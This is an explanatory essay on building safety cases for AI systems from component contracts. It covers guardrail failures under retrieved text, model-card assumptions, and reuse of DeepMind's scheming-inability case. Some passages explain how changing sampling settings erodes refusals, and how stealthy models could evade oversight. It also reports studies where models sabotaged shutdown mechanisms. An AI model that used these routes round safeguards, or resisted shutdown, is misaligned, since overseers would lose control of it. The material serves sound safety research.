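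One of Zhao's sample safety policies requires the language model to score above 0.95 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Suppose the supplier measured 0.97 by sending the model questions alone, but the chatbot sends each question with several pages of documents. The model file is the same, so its hash still matches. The score is also above 0.95, so the release passes the policy.

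The rechecking procedure wouldn't help either, because adding a retriever to an existing chatbot doesn't change the model and guardrail files, so the software would reuse their stored results. For subjects that are hard to measure, Zhao suggests requiring a digitally signed approval from a human expert. The insurer could ask an expert to compare the contexts, but the expert would need to know that retrieved documents make a difference.

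### Harmless passages change the verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. It used three versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify harmful content, and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, instructed to act as guardrails.

They collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets. For each question, a keyword-based retriever selected the five best matches from about 28 million passages of English Wikipedia. Each guardrail then classified the question twice, once alone and once with the passages attached. The question was equally harmful both times, so the verdict should have been the same. They call any change of verdict a flip.

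To test output guardrails, the researchers had eight language models answer the questions with the passages in the prompt, which produced about 54,000 answers. The guardrails judged each answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its passages. The answers had no safe or unsafe labels, so the researchers hand-labelled 150 of the cases where a guardrail's verdict changed.

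| | Input guardrails | Output guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five models | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips that reversed a correct verdict | 72% | 64% (of 150) |

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input guardrail. It changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, letting through roughly 1,470 harmful questions that it had previously blocked and blocking about 160 that it had previously let through.

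A guardrail that was stable in one role could be unstable in the other. Of the five, gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable on inputs but the least stable on outputs. Whether the flips made judgements better or worse also varied. When Llama Guard 3 judged answers, only a third of its 30 hand-labelled flips were mistakes, so the passages may have helped it overall.

She and her colleagues also tried 1,569 harmless questions, many of them chosen because they sound dangerous. Input guardrails changed their verdicts on about 14% of these, but only a third of the changes were mistakes, so false alarms fell. The most likely explanation is that encyclopedia text pushes the verdict towards "safe" whatever the question is. An engineer who tested only harmless questions might therefore conclude that the passages had improved the guardrail.

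A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. As an output guardrail, gpt-oss-20B flipped on 12.4% of answers with one passage and 15.5% with eight. But more passages could make the flips more harmful. For Llama Guard 4 as an input guardrail, the share of flips that were mistakes rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Random passages caused somewhat fewer flips than relevant ones for most of the guardrails, and a different type of retriever also reduced flips, but neither came close to eliminating them.

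One attempted remedy, letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer before answering, lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. The smaller gpt-oss model often ran out of space while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. The other remedy, an instruction to ignore any retrieved passages, reduced flips for all five output guardrails but only three of the five input guardrails. In four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips were mistakes.

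### Newer guardrails hold up better, at a price

Buying a better guardrail may not solve the problem. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, including several newer models, by hiding harmful text inside harmless Wikipedia text. On average, the share of harmful samples that the guardrails detected fell by about 50 percentage points as the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000. Five of She and colleagues' passages would total roughly 1,000 words.

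| Guardrail | Detected, 250 words | Detected, 1,000 words | Detected, 32,000 words | False alarms, 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 68.9% | 20.4% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 50.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 14.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

The first two would suit a chatbot with five short passages much better than the Llama Guards, if the insurer can accept false alarms on a fifth to a third of harmless text. The samples came from test sets that include deliberately tricky cases, so real customers might set off fewer false alarms.

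Chen and colleagues also tested whether the guardrails failed because the text was long or because so little of it was harmful. They repeated the harmful sample until it filled the whole length. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the space, so dilution caused most of the drop. This may explain why one passage was enough in She and colleagues' experiment, since a passage of 1,000 characters is much longer than a typical question. The two studies differ on the effect of relevance. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails did slightly better when the surrounding text was on the same topic, but the effect was small in both studies.

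If dilution is the problem, an integrator can split the text into short segments, check each one separately and block the whole text if any segment fails. With 128-word segments, the average score of six guardrails, which counts both misses and false alarms, rose from 40 to 77 out of 100 on the longest texts. It rose from 74 to 80 on 1,000-word texts and fell slightly on 250-word texts.

Checking a text in segments takes more computation and gives the guardrail more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless text of eight segments with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. A harmful request that spans two segments might also look harmless in each.

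### The language model changes too

Retrieved passages can also change how safely the model answers. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, with and without retrieval. Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Even when the retrieved documents were safe, the rate was 7.9%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

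It isn't obvious how safe documents could lead to unsafe answers. An and colleagues suggested that a harmless passage about, say, explosives might prompt the model to bring up dangerous details from its training data. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested this more carefully on five open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They skipped the retriever and gave each model one of four sets of documents:

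- no documents;
- documents that included the answer to the harmful question;
- documents on the same topic without the answer;
- random harmless documents.

All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer. Ministral-3-8B answered 26% of the harmful questions correctly with no documents and 91% with documents that contained the answer. With documents that were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they were with no documents, or safer, and a fourth was only slightly less safe. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B. In one case, it refused a question about chemical weapons when it had no documents, but when it had related documents, it noted that they didn't contain the answer and then gave instructions anyway.

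So An and colleagues' explanation seems to fit only some models. Random documents produced the safest behaviour, partly because the models often replied that the documents didn't contain the information. Such refusals give an integrator little assurance, since the model might answer once somebody adds the right document.

Phi-4-14B and Llama-3.1-8B were the two safest models in tests without documents, and they also came first and second with documents. But Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third place to last when the documents contained the answer or covered the same topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, so their results don't show how the strongest current models behave.

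An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three guardrails flagged it, but the guardrails often disagreed. On questions about fraud and scams, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of the answers and ShieldGemma only 0.2%. ShieldGemma screens for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and has no category for fraud. In Zhao's framework, both suppliers could publish a score under the heading "harmful content", and software that compared only the headings would treat the scores as interchangeable. An insurer worried about fraud would need to compare the definitions behind the scores.

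### Writing the missing assumption

Suppose that a supplier tested its input guardrail on bare questions and found that it caught 95% of the harmful ones. Those tests would support a contract like this:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption about each input | The user's message in English, with no retrieved text in the input |
| Assumption about settings | The tested model version, instructions and list of harm categories; use as an input guardrail only |
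| Assumption about the population | Harmful messages similar to those in the supplier's test set |
| Guarantee | The guardrail catches at least 95% of harmful messages |

The assumption "no retrieved text in the input" is precise, and an engineer can check it in minutes by recording what the guardrail receives. But a supplier could have left it out in good faith, because a harmless encyclopedia passage doesn't look like a threat to a guardrail. Graydon and Bate argued that integrators have to search for undeclared assumptions in the system they are building. She et al. did part of that search for everyone who uses these five models.

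With the added words, a guardrail that misses too many questions in the chatbot no longer breaks its contract, but the chatbot is no safer. The integrator therefore has to show that the assumption holds or obtain a different guarantee.

### Keeping the passages away from the guardrail

The easiest way to discharge the assumption is to have the guardrail check only the user's message. *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, part of the guardrail documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that the developer can put tags around the user's question so that the guardrail ignores everything outside them. Without tags, most of the filters check the entire prompt, so a developer who forgets them will violate the assumption. AWS also recommends a new random tag for each request, because a user who knew the tag could close it early and put harmful text after it.

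Developers can also avoid tags. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, they can have the guardrail check the question before the retriever runs, when there are no passages to send. Similarly, they can send an output guardrail the question and the answer without the passages.

This restores the conditions of the supplier's test, but nothing now checks the passages. AWS justifies not checking them by saying that search results come from "trusted sources". That is another assumption, which whoever manages the document collection is responsible for meeting. If the collection includes customer reviews, a customer could put instructions to the chatbot in a review. A trustworthy source can also contain dangerous information, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser found with Wikipedia. The insurer could check each document when it enters the collection, splitting long documents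 into segments.

Some questions also can be understood only alongside the passages. "Give me the full steps for the second method" is harmless by itself, so the input guardrail has no basis for blocking it, and the insurer has to rely on the output guardrail.

Other checks, such as whether an answer is faithful to the documents, can't work without the passages. IBM's Granite Guardian models can check a prompt or an answer for harmful text. As separate tasks, they can also check whether retrieved text is relevant and whether an answer agrees with it. An integrator can send the passages to the relevance and agreement checks and withhold them from the harm check.

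### Testing the assembled chatbot

The insurer can instead replace the supplier's guarantee with a new one. It attaches passages from its own collection to a set of harmful questions and measures what percentage the guardrail catches. If the guardrail catches 88%, the insurer puts that figure in the safety case and no longer needs the assumption about retrieved text.

But the new figure also depends on assumptions. It applies to one document collection, retriever, template and number of passages, and results from She and colleagues suggest that changing the retriever, template, number of passages or type of document could alter it. For an output guardrail, the figure also depends on which language model wrote the answers. Answers from Google's Gemma-7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20B. Eight language models and five guardrails already give 40 combinations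 to test. The insurer has to test only the one it uses, but it must repeat the test when a supplier updates its product, and the supplier may not announce every update.

A test of the whole chatbot can also fail without showing why. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each company in the chain usually sees only the parts it manages. A dangerous answer might be caused by the document, the model, the guardrail or a combination of them. They argue that auditors should examine how the parts affect each other, as well as test the parts and the whole. The insurer can do some of this by recording each part's inputs and outputs, as She and colleagues did when they changed only the guardrail's input and kept the answer fixed.

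The insurer can use either of the two methods for the guardrail, but it has to test the language model again, because a model that never received the passages could not answer from them.

The safety case depends heavily on which test result is used. Suppose the chatbot uses Llama-3-8B, and its input guardrail receives only the user's message and misses 5% of harmful questions. The chatbot gives an unsafe answer only if the guardrail and the model both fail on the same question, so the smaller of their failure rates is an upper limit on how often harmful questions get unsafe answers. An and colleagues' figure for the model without retrieval would put that limit at 0.3%. Their figure with retrieval is 9.2%, so the limit becomes the guardrail's 5%, about 17 times as high. If the failures were independent, the true rate with retrieval would be only about 0.5%, but a question worded cleverly enough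 to get past the guardrail may also get past the model.

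## An open-weight language model's documentation read as a contract

The insurer can test its finished chatbot, but it first has to choose a language model, relying on what the developer publishes. Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a document covering its design, intended uses, test results and known limitations. They don't write model cards as contracts, so an integrator who wants to use one in a safety case has to work out what the developer promises and under what conditions.

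Open-weight models are a good place to try reading documentation as a contract. The developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the integrator then controls everything around them. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has about 30 billion weights and can run on a powerful laptop. Meta designed it for agents that read documents, use software tools and write code. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of models, reproduces Meta's model card on its page *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

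Meta has since released a much larger model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model met the company's thresholds for release, but Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report on launch day. Muse Glimmer is easier to read as a contract.

Suppose a tutoring company wants to install Muse Glimmer on its pupils' laptops as a homework helper. What could the company claim in a safety case based on the model card?

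### The licence promises nothing

Muse Glimmer is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The licence also provides the software "as is", without warranties, and makes users responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. Legally, Meta guarantees nothing about the model's behaviour. Meta's list of forbidden uses adds little, because it rules out illegal uses and uses that the licence prohibits, and Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what people do with the software.

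The terms also depend on where an integrator gets the model. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* describes a trial service that offers the same model under NVIDIA's own terms, while the base model stays under Apache 2.0. Customers of that service never handle the weights, so they have to trust NVIDIA to run the version that Meta tested.

So the guarantees in the card are guarantees only in the engineering sense: claims about behaviour, with some evidence behind them.

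### What Meta claims about the model

Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer in four areas: harmful content, the risks of acting as an agent, privacy, and what it calls preparedness, which covers the most severe risks. Rewritten as guarantees, its main safety statements look like this:

| Guarantee | Evidence in the card |
|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests and responds sensibly to borderline ones | No refusal rate |
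| It resists instructions hidden in the material it reads | 28.4% of attacks succeeded in one test |
| It discloses personal information only where appropriate | Violation score of 26.4 in one test (lower is better) |
| It asks before taking irreversible actions | No figure |
| Chemical and biological risk is moderate or lower | Six knowledge and laboratory tests; a separate assessment of obstacles facing real attackers |
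| Cyber and loss-of-control risk is moderate or lower | Inferred from another model |

The second row shows why an integrator needs the number as well as the word "resists", since 28.4% of the attacks worked. If an agent met ten such attacks, each with an independent 28.4% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.716¹⁰, or about 96%. The two models of similar size in Meta's comparison scored 25.6% and 40.3%, so Muse Glimmer isn't unusually bad at this. But no integrator could base a safety case on any of these figures without further protection, and Meta recommends that a person confirm irreversible actions.

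For the last row, Meta reasons that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, the model it was distilled from, which has the same risk rating in both areas. However, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concludes that the remaining risks are acceptable for Muse Spark's deployment within Meta AI, the company's own assistant, after tests found elevated risks before mitigations. If Muse Spark got its cyber rating because it lacked dangerous abilities, a weaker model should get the same rating. But that doesn't follow if the rating depended on safeguards inside Meta AI, because people can run Muse Glimmer's weights without them.

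Part of Meta's argument about chemical and biological risk is that Muse Glimmer scored lower than Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on all six tests. This is good evidence that the release adds little to what people can already download, but not that the risk itself is low.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a more demanding test. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b (trained it further) as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. A guarantee that holds under such a test needs a weaker assumption, because it no longer requires people to leave the weights unchanged. Nobody can enforce that requirement for an open-weight model, and OpenAI notes that it cannot revoke access after release.

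### What the claims take for granted

The conditions behind these guarantees are scattered through the card, and some are missing from it.

| Assumption | Stated? | Precise enough to test? | Who could test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are a version that Meta released | Yes | Yes | Integrator |
| Sampling settings: temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | Only as advice for best performance | Yes | Integrator |
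| Reasoning strength is "high" | Yes, for the benchmark scores | Yes | Integrator |
| The rest of the system prompt matches the one in the tests | No | No | Nobody, unless Meta publishes its prompts |
| Users write in a "strongly supported" language | Yes | No, the card doesn't name the languages | Integrator, for its own languages |
| Filters screen the inputs and outputs | Yes, for some tests | No, the card doesn't name the filters | Integrator, once Meta names them |
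| Users are adults | Yes | Yes | Integrator, with some errors |
| Few users are skilled misusers | No | No | Integrator, partly, after launch |

Meta says it evaluated systems that combined Muse Glimmer with "those safeguards" to filter prompts and responses, but the passage doesn't mention any safeguards before that. The card for Meta's older Llama 3.1 models has almost the same sentence, but it names Llama Guard 3 instead of "those safeguards". Somebody who downloads only Muse Glimmer's weights doesn't have the system that Meta tested. Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails, but the experiments with retrieved passages showed that one guardrail can't be substituted for another without a test.

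The first row also leaves out the choice of which version to run. Most laptops can't hold the model at full precision, so Meta offers two compressed versions that store each weight in roughly 4 bits. It reports average losses of 0.2% and 1.0% across 15 common benchmarks. An average loss of 1.0% could mean 1% on every benchmark, or 15% on one and nothing on the others. The benchmarks measure accuracy, not whether the compressed model still refuses what the original refused. Meta warns of "minor quality differences in edge cases", and people who try to get round a model's refusals look for edge cases. Unsloth also makes its own compressed versions, which are further from what Meta tested.

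Meta writes that it trained the model on more than 100 languages and did not evaluate it on all of them. OpenAI comes closer to the separate guarantees that Herd and colleagues wanted for each driving situation, because it reports the gpt-oss models' scores on the same exam questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning level, gpt-oss-20B scored 81.2% in Spanish, 60.7% in Swahili and 50.1% in Yoruba, while the larger model scored 72.3% in Swahili. The exam measures knowledge, not safety, but a similar table of refusal rates by language would let an integrator look up the languages its users speak.

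The tutoring company has a bigger problem with age. Meta doesn't intend anyone under 18 to use the model, and makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if children might use their systems. The assumption that users are adults is the easiest of the card's assumptions about people to check, because the company has its pupils' dates of birth and can see that it is false. Meta therefore guarantees nothing about how the model behaves with these pupils, and the company must gather its own evidence on how the model responds to a 14-year-old.

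### Why sampling settings belong in the contract

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software around it uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Temperature controls how random the choice is. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely words, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Sampling settings such as top-p can decide whether a model refuses. Take a simplified case in which a harmful request leaves the model with only two possible first words. One begins a refusal and has a 96% probability, and the other begins a helpful answer and has 4%. With top-p at 0.95, the model samples only from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The refusal word meets that threshold alone, so the model always refuses. If an integrator switches top-p off, the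 model begins a helpful answer 4% of the time, and somebody who asks 20 times has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of getting at least one helpful start.

The software divides the model's internal scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so at temperature T the odds between two words are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. Here the original odds are 24 to 1 against the model starting to help. At a temperature of 2 they fall to √24, or about 4.9 to 1, and the model starts to help about 17% of the time.

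Real answers run to hundreds of words, and a model can change course partway through. But Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, found that changing only the sampling settings often made the safety training of older open models fail. An integrator can check three numbers in a configuration file in seconds, so the card should state which numbers the safety results depend on, as well as which give the best performance.

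The settings vary even within Muse Glimmer's card. Meta recommends a temperature of 1.0 for normal use but measured the model's speed with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next word.

### One word in the system prompt

Both Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss take their reasoning level, which controls how long they think before answering, from a word in the system prompt. OpenAI tested its models at three levels, which amounts to an experiment on the system prompt with the weights held fixed. These are some of the scores for gpt-oss-20B:

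| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition, without tools | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 |
| Airline customer service with software tools | 32.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| Health conversations, on points that several doctors agreed on | 84.9 | 83.0 | 82.6 |

The same change in wording more than doubled the mathematics score, slightly lowered the health score, and raised the customer-service score before lowering it again. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, nobody could have predicted the health and customer-service results from the mathematics result.

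These tests measure ability, whereas *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) examined disobedience. The researchers gave models a series of simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the work was finished, and in some versions told them explicitly to allow the shutdown. Some models still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in the worst case 97% of the time. The rate depended on how clearly the researchers worded the instruction and where they put it. Models were consistently less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, even though developers train them to give the system prompt priority over the user's message.

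That matters for gpt-oss, which has an explicit order of priority for instructions: system message, developer, user, the model itself, then tools. The shutdown experiments used other models, but they give integrators a reason to test the plausible assumption that moving a safety rule up this order can only make gpt-oss follow it more reliably.

Changing the prompt can also do damage in a product. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and brought in old instructions, including one to mirror the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. A supplier's test report on that model would have been as valid during those 16 hours as before.

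### An exact text with an uncertain effect

An integrator can compare the hashes of its own system prompt and the one the supplier tested. If they match, the assumption holds exactly, but they will nearly always differ. The supplier tested a default prompt, or several, while the tutoring company needs one that explains who the pupils are, which subjects they study and that the model shouldn't simply write their essays. A contract that allows only the supplier's prompt is therefore nearly useless, even though it is precise.

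A supplier can test a component at the lowest and highest temperature or voltage in a range and use physics to argue that it will work in between. Prompts don't lie on a scale like this, and no theory of language models is good enough to predict how a model will behave under untested prompts from how it behaved under tested ones. If a model refuses harmful requests under "You are a helpful tutor" and "You are a strict examiner", that is little help in predicting what it will do under "You are a friendly older pupil".

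Sampling can help a little. Suppose a supplier drew 59 prompts at random from those its customers use, and the model met its guarantee under every one. If 5% or more of the customers' prompts broke the guarantee, the probability of 59 passes would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So the supplier could claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of its customers' prompts break the guarantee. That would be useful to a regulator concerned with the customers as a whole, but the tutoring company wants to know about one prompt, which might be among those that break the guarantee and may be unlike any the supplier has seen.

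The company therefore has to test its own prompt. It can measure refusals with the exact prompt, weights and settings it will ship, record a hash of each, and repeat the test whenever a hash changes. The new guarantee is narrow, but it applies to the product the company ships. If the company has a separate prompt for each of 40 subjects and wants 300 trials per prompt, it needs 12,000 trials. It would probably do better to use one prompt for all subjects and let the pupil's message supply the topic.

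### Estimating who will try to misuse it

Hashes are no help with the last assumption in the table, that few users are skilled misusers. Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could replace this vague assumption with an estimate. They describe a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant that people might use to cause serious harm:

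1. The developer pays testers to try to get round the safeguards, and estimates how much effort it takes.
2. It puts this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the extra effort discourages misuse and how much risk is left.
3. It keeps testing after release, so that the risk estimate rises if the safeguards become easier to evade, and it can respond quickly.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the second step works. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to commit a certain kind of fraud. Without AI, 4% of them succeed. With an assistant that helps freely, 10% would. The assistant has safeguards that take about 20 hours to get round, and 90% of the fraudsters give up before that and carry on without it. The expected number of successful frauds is

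900 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.10 = 46,

compared with 40 if the assistant didn't exist and 100 if it had no safeguards. The assistant is therefore responsible for 6 extra frauds a year instead of 60. If somebody then publishes an easier way round the safeguards, and only half of the fraudsters give up, the total rises to 500 × 0.04 + 500 × 0.10 = 70, and the assistant is responsible for 30.

This makes the assumptions about users visible, so a critic can dispute them one at a time, but their values are still poorly known. In the example, the result depends on how many people try, how long they persist, how often they succeed without help, and how often they succeed with it. An integrator can hire testers, as the developer did, to measure how much effort it takes to evade its own safeguards. It can also estimate from its records how many accounts make suspicious requests, although it will miss people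 who hide their purpose well. It is unlikely to know how often would-be fraudsters succeed, with or without AI, and would need research by the police, banks or outside experts to find out. For rarer and more serious crimes, there may be almost no data.

Open weights undermine the estimate in another way. The hypothetical developer runs the assistant itself, so it can watch for new forms of misuse and strengthen the safeguards. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do neither. A fraudster who finds the tutoring company's filters inconvenient can get Muse Glimmer elsewhere and run it without them. The company didn't create that risk and can't reduce it, so its safety case should cover the misuse that its own product makes easier, for instance by giving a working model to teenagers who would never have installed one.

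Unlike the operator of a public chatbot, the company knows its pupils by name and can limit the product to them. Running the model entirely on the laptops makes Muse Glimmer attractive for privacy, but the company then won't see what pupils ask unless the software sends it records, and parents may object to that. Without those records, the company loses its main source of evidence about its users.

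### What model cards usually leave out

Muse Glimmer's card is more informative than most. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most often. The sections they most often left empty included evaluation and limitations, where an integrator would look for guarantees and assumptions.

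The study covers a huge number of small projects as well as large companies' products, and it is now more than two years old. More recent surveys of leading developers are not much more encouraging. In the 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, academic researchers' yearly scoring of major AI companies, the average fell to 40 points out of 100 from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. They found companies especially secretive about training data and about how people use the models after release. An integrator needs the usage information to judge whether its own users resemble any the supplier has seen.

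Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Meta describes Muse Glimmer's training data in a single sentence, as public material, third-party data and information from its own products. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that disclosed more, releasing its model's weights, data and training code.

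A better template for model cards might solve part of the problem, because some of what integrators need is simple. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023), Khairunnesa and colleagues extracted 413 unwritten rules for using four popular machine-learning libraries from questions that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow. Most often, the missing rule was a limit on a single input to a function or a requirement to call functions in a certain order. Software can check rules like these automatically.

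OpenAI's card for the gpt-oss models contains a rule of this type. The models expect conversations in a special format, and the software should delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. A programmer could easily miss this, but a library could enforce it automatically. But the rules that Khairunnesa and colleagues collected are about how to call the code, so none could express the condition that a model refuses reliably only if its users are mostly honest.

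A complete card still wouldn't be a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI developers for arguing that a model is safe because tests after training found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. Developers do publish some evidence about how they made their models safer during development. OpenAI reports that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the gpt-oss training data, and Meta lists the types of safety training that Muse Glimmer received. But an integrator can't tell from such a list how well the training worked, or in which conditions it might fail.

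### Do AI components combine like bricks or like soup?

All this assumes that a language model is a component, with a boundary between one party's responsibility and another's. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, doubt that it has such a boundary. They write that connecting two Lego bricks doesn't change the shape or colour of either, whereas AI components tend to mix like the ingredients of a blended soup.

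Their main example is fine-tuning. If the tutoring company trains Muse Glimmer further on its own lessons, the result is a single new set of weights that can't be separated into Meta's part and the company's. Hopkins and colleagues formally define a supply chain as non-modular if different combinations of upstream steps could have produced a final component with the same behaviour, so nobody can work backwards from the behaviour to the steps. If the fine-tuned tutor gives a pupil dangerous advice, the company may be unable to tell whether the fault came from Meta's training, its own lessons or a combination of the two.

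They also point out that control is spread across several organisations. If a supplier updates its model, products built on it may break, and integrators cannot reverse some upstream changes.

A contract can deal with the second problem by fixing the weights and the configuration. Open weights help here because a supplier can replace a model rented over the internet, but a downloaded file stays the same until somebody changes it, and a hash check will detect any change. The contract should also fix the compressed version, the software that runs the model, the message format, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the filters. An upstream update can then affect the product only when the integrator installs it. However, the integrator also misses the supplier's safety improvements until it has repeated its tests.

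Fixing the weights only partly answers the soup objection. The formal definition concerns blame, which requires reasoning backwards from a result to its causes. An assume-guarantee contract only needs to state how the component behaves with given weights under given conditions. People can test that without knowing what went into the model, just as they can test a soup without the recipe. A fine-tuned model can therefore have a good contract, but it has to be a new one. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The tutoring company therefore can't assume that Meta's safety results still hold after fine-tuning on a few thousand algebra lessons.

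Some AI components affect their neighbours only in limited ways. Muse Glimmer comes with a small second model, called a drafter, that guesses the next 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The main model checks the guesses, keeps the correct ones and replaces the rest. According to Unsloth's copy of the card, this makes the model about three times as fast on one graphics card without affecting the quality of its output. If the checking works as designed, a bad drafter can slow the model down but can't change its answers. An integrator could then use a drafter from an unknown supplier without changing the safety argument, except for any claims about speed.

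The drafter is modular because the main model can check every guess exactly and with little computation. Nobody has an equally good check for whether an answer is safe to show a 14-year-old. If the tutoring company fine-tunes Muse Glimmer, it can still cite Meta's model card for the model's origin, but it becomes the supplier for claims about refusals, privacy and hidden instructions, and must produce its own evidence for them.

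## A robotics company tries to reuse a laboratory's safety case

The tutoring company had to piece together a contract from a model card, but an integrator using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could start from a safety case. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument that this model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

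Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to use that argument as a ready-made module. For 12 weeks, a team of four played RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster and more cheaply. The company already has a safety case for software written by people, so the team concentrated on the risks the agent added. They played both the experts who write the safety case and the manager who has to act on it. They mainly wanted to test a method for showing that such a manager understands the decision, but they also learned a lot about reusing a laboratory's safety case.

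### How DeepMind argued

Barrett and Bloomfield had already worked on an outside review of DeepMind's case, published as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with the wrong goals would need both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about its own situation, such as who checks its work. Stealth is the ability to get round those checks.
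2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on a set of test tasks.

If both steps are right, the conclusion follows. This is called an inability argument, and it is attractive because DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model has good goals, which would be much harder.

According to the reviewers, DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The required level of stealth therefore depends on the oversight as well as on the model.

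Suppose a model hides faults in software so well that a careful reviewer misses one in 100 and a hurried reviewer misses one in ten. If the model hides ten faults and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the probability that the careful reviewer misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. For the hurried reviewer, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The model could be called nearly harmless only at the company with the careful reviewer, even though its ability is the same at both.

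### Buying the model without the organisation

As a contract, DeepMind's case looks roughly like this:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Assumption | The model works inside Google, under oversight at least as effective as the oversight of human employees |
| Guarantee | The model cannot cause severe harm, even if its goals are wrong |

This assumption fails outside Google, so RobotCorp cannot discharge it and the contract gives no guarantee. RobotCorp buys access to the model, but it does not get the engineers who review code at Google, the rules about who can approve a change, or the staff who investigate when something looks wrong. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability argument was really a control argument, one that relies on the people and safeguards around the model.

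RobotCorp could try to build equally good oversight, but it would need to know what to copy, and the assumption was too vague to check even for Google. The reviewers found no description of who reviews the model's work, who can block it or how quickly they can act. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

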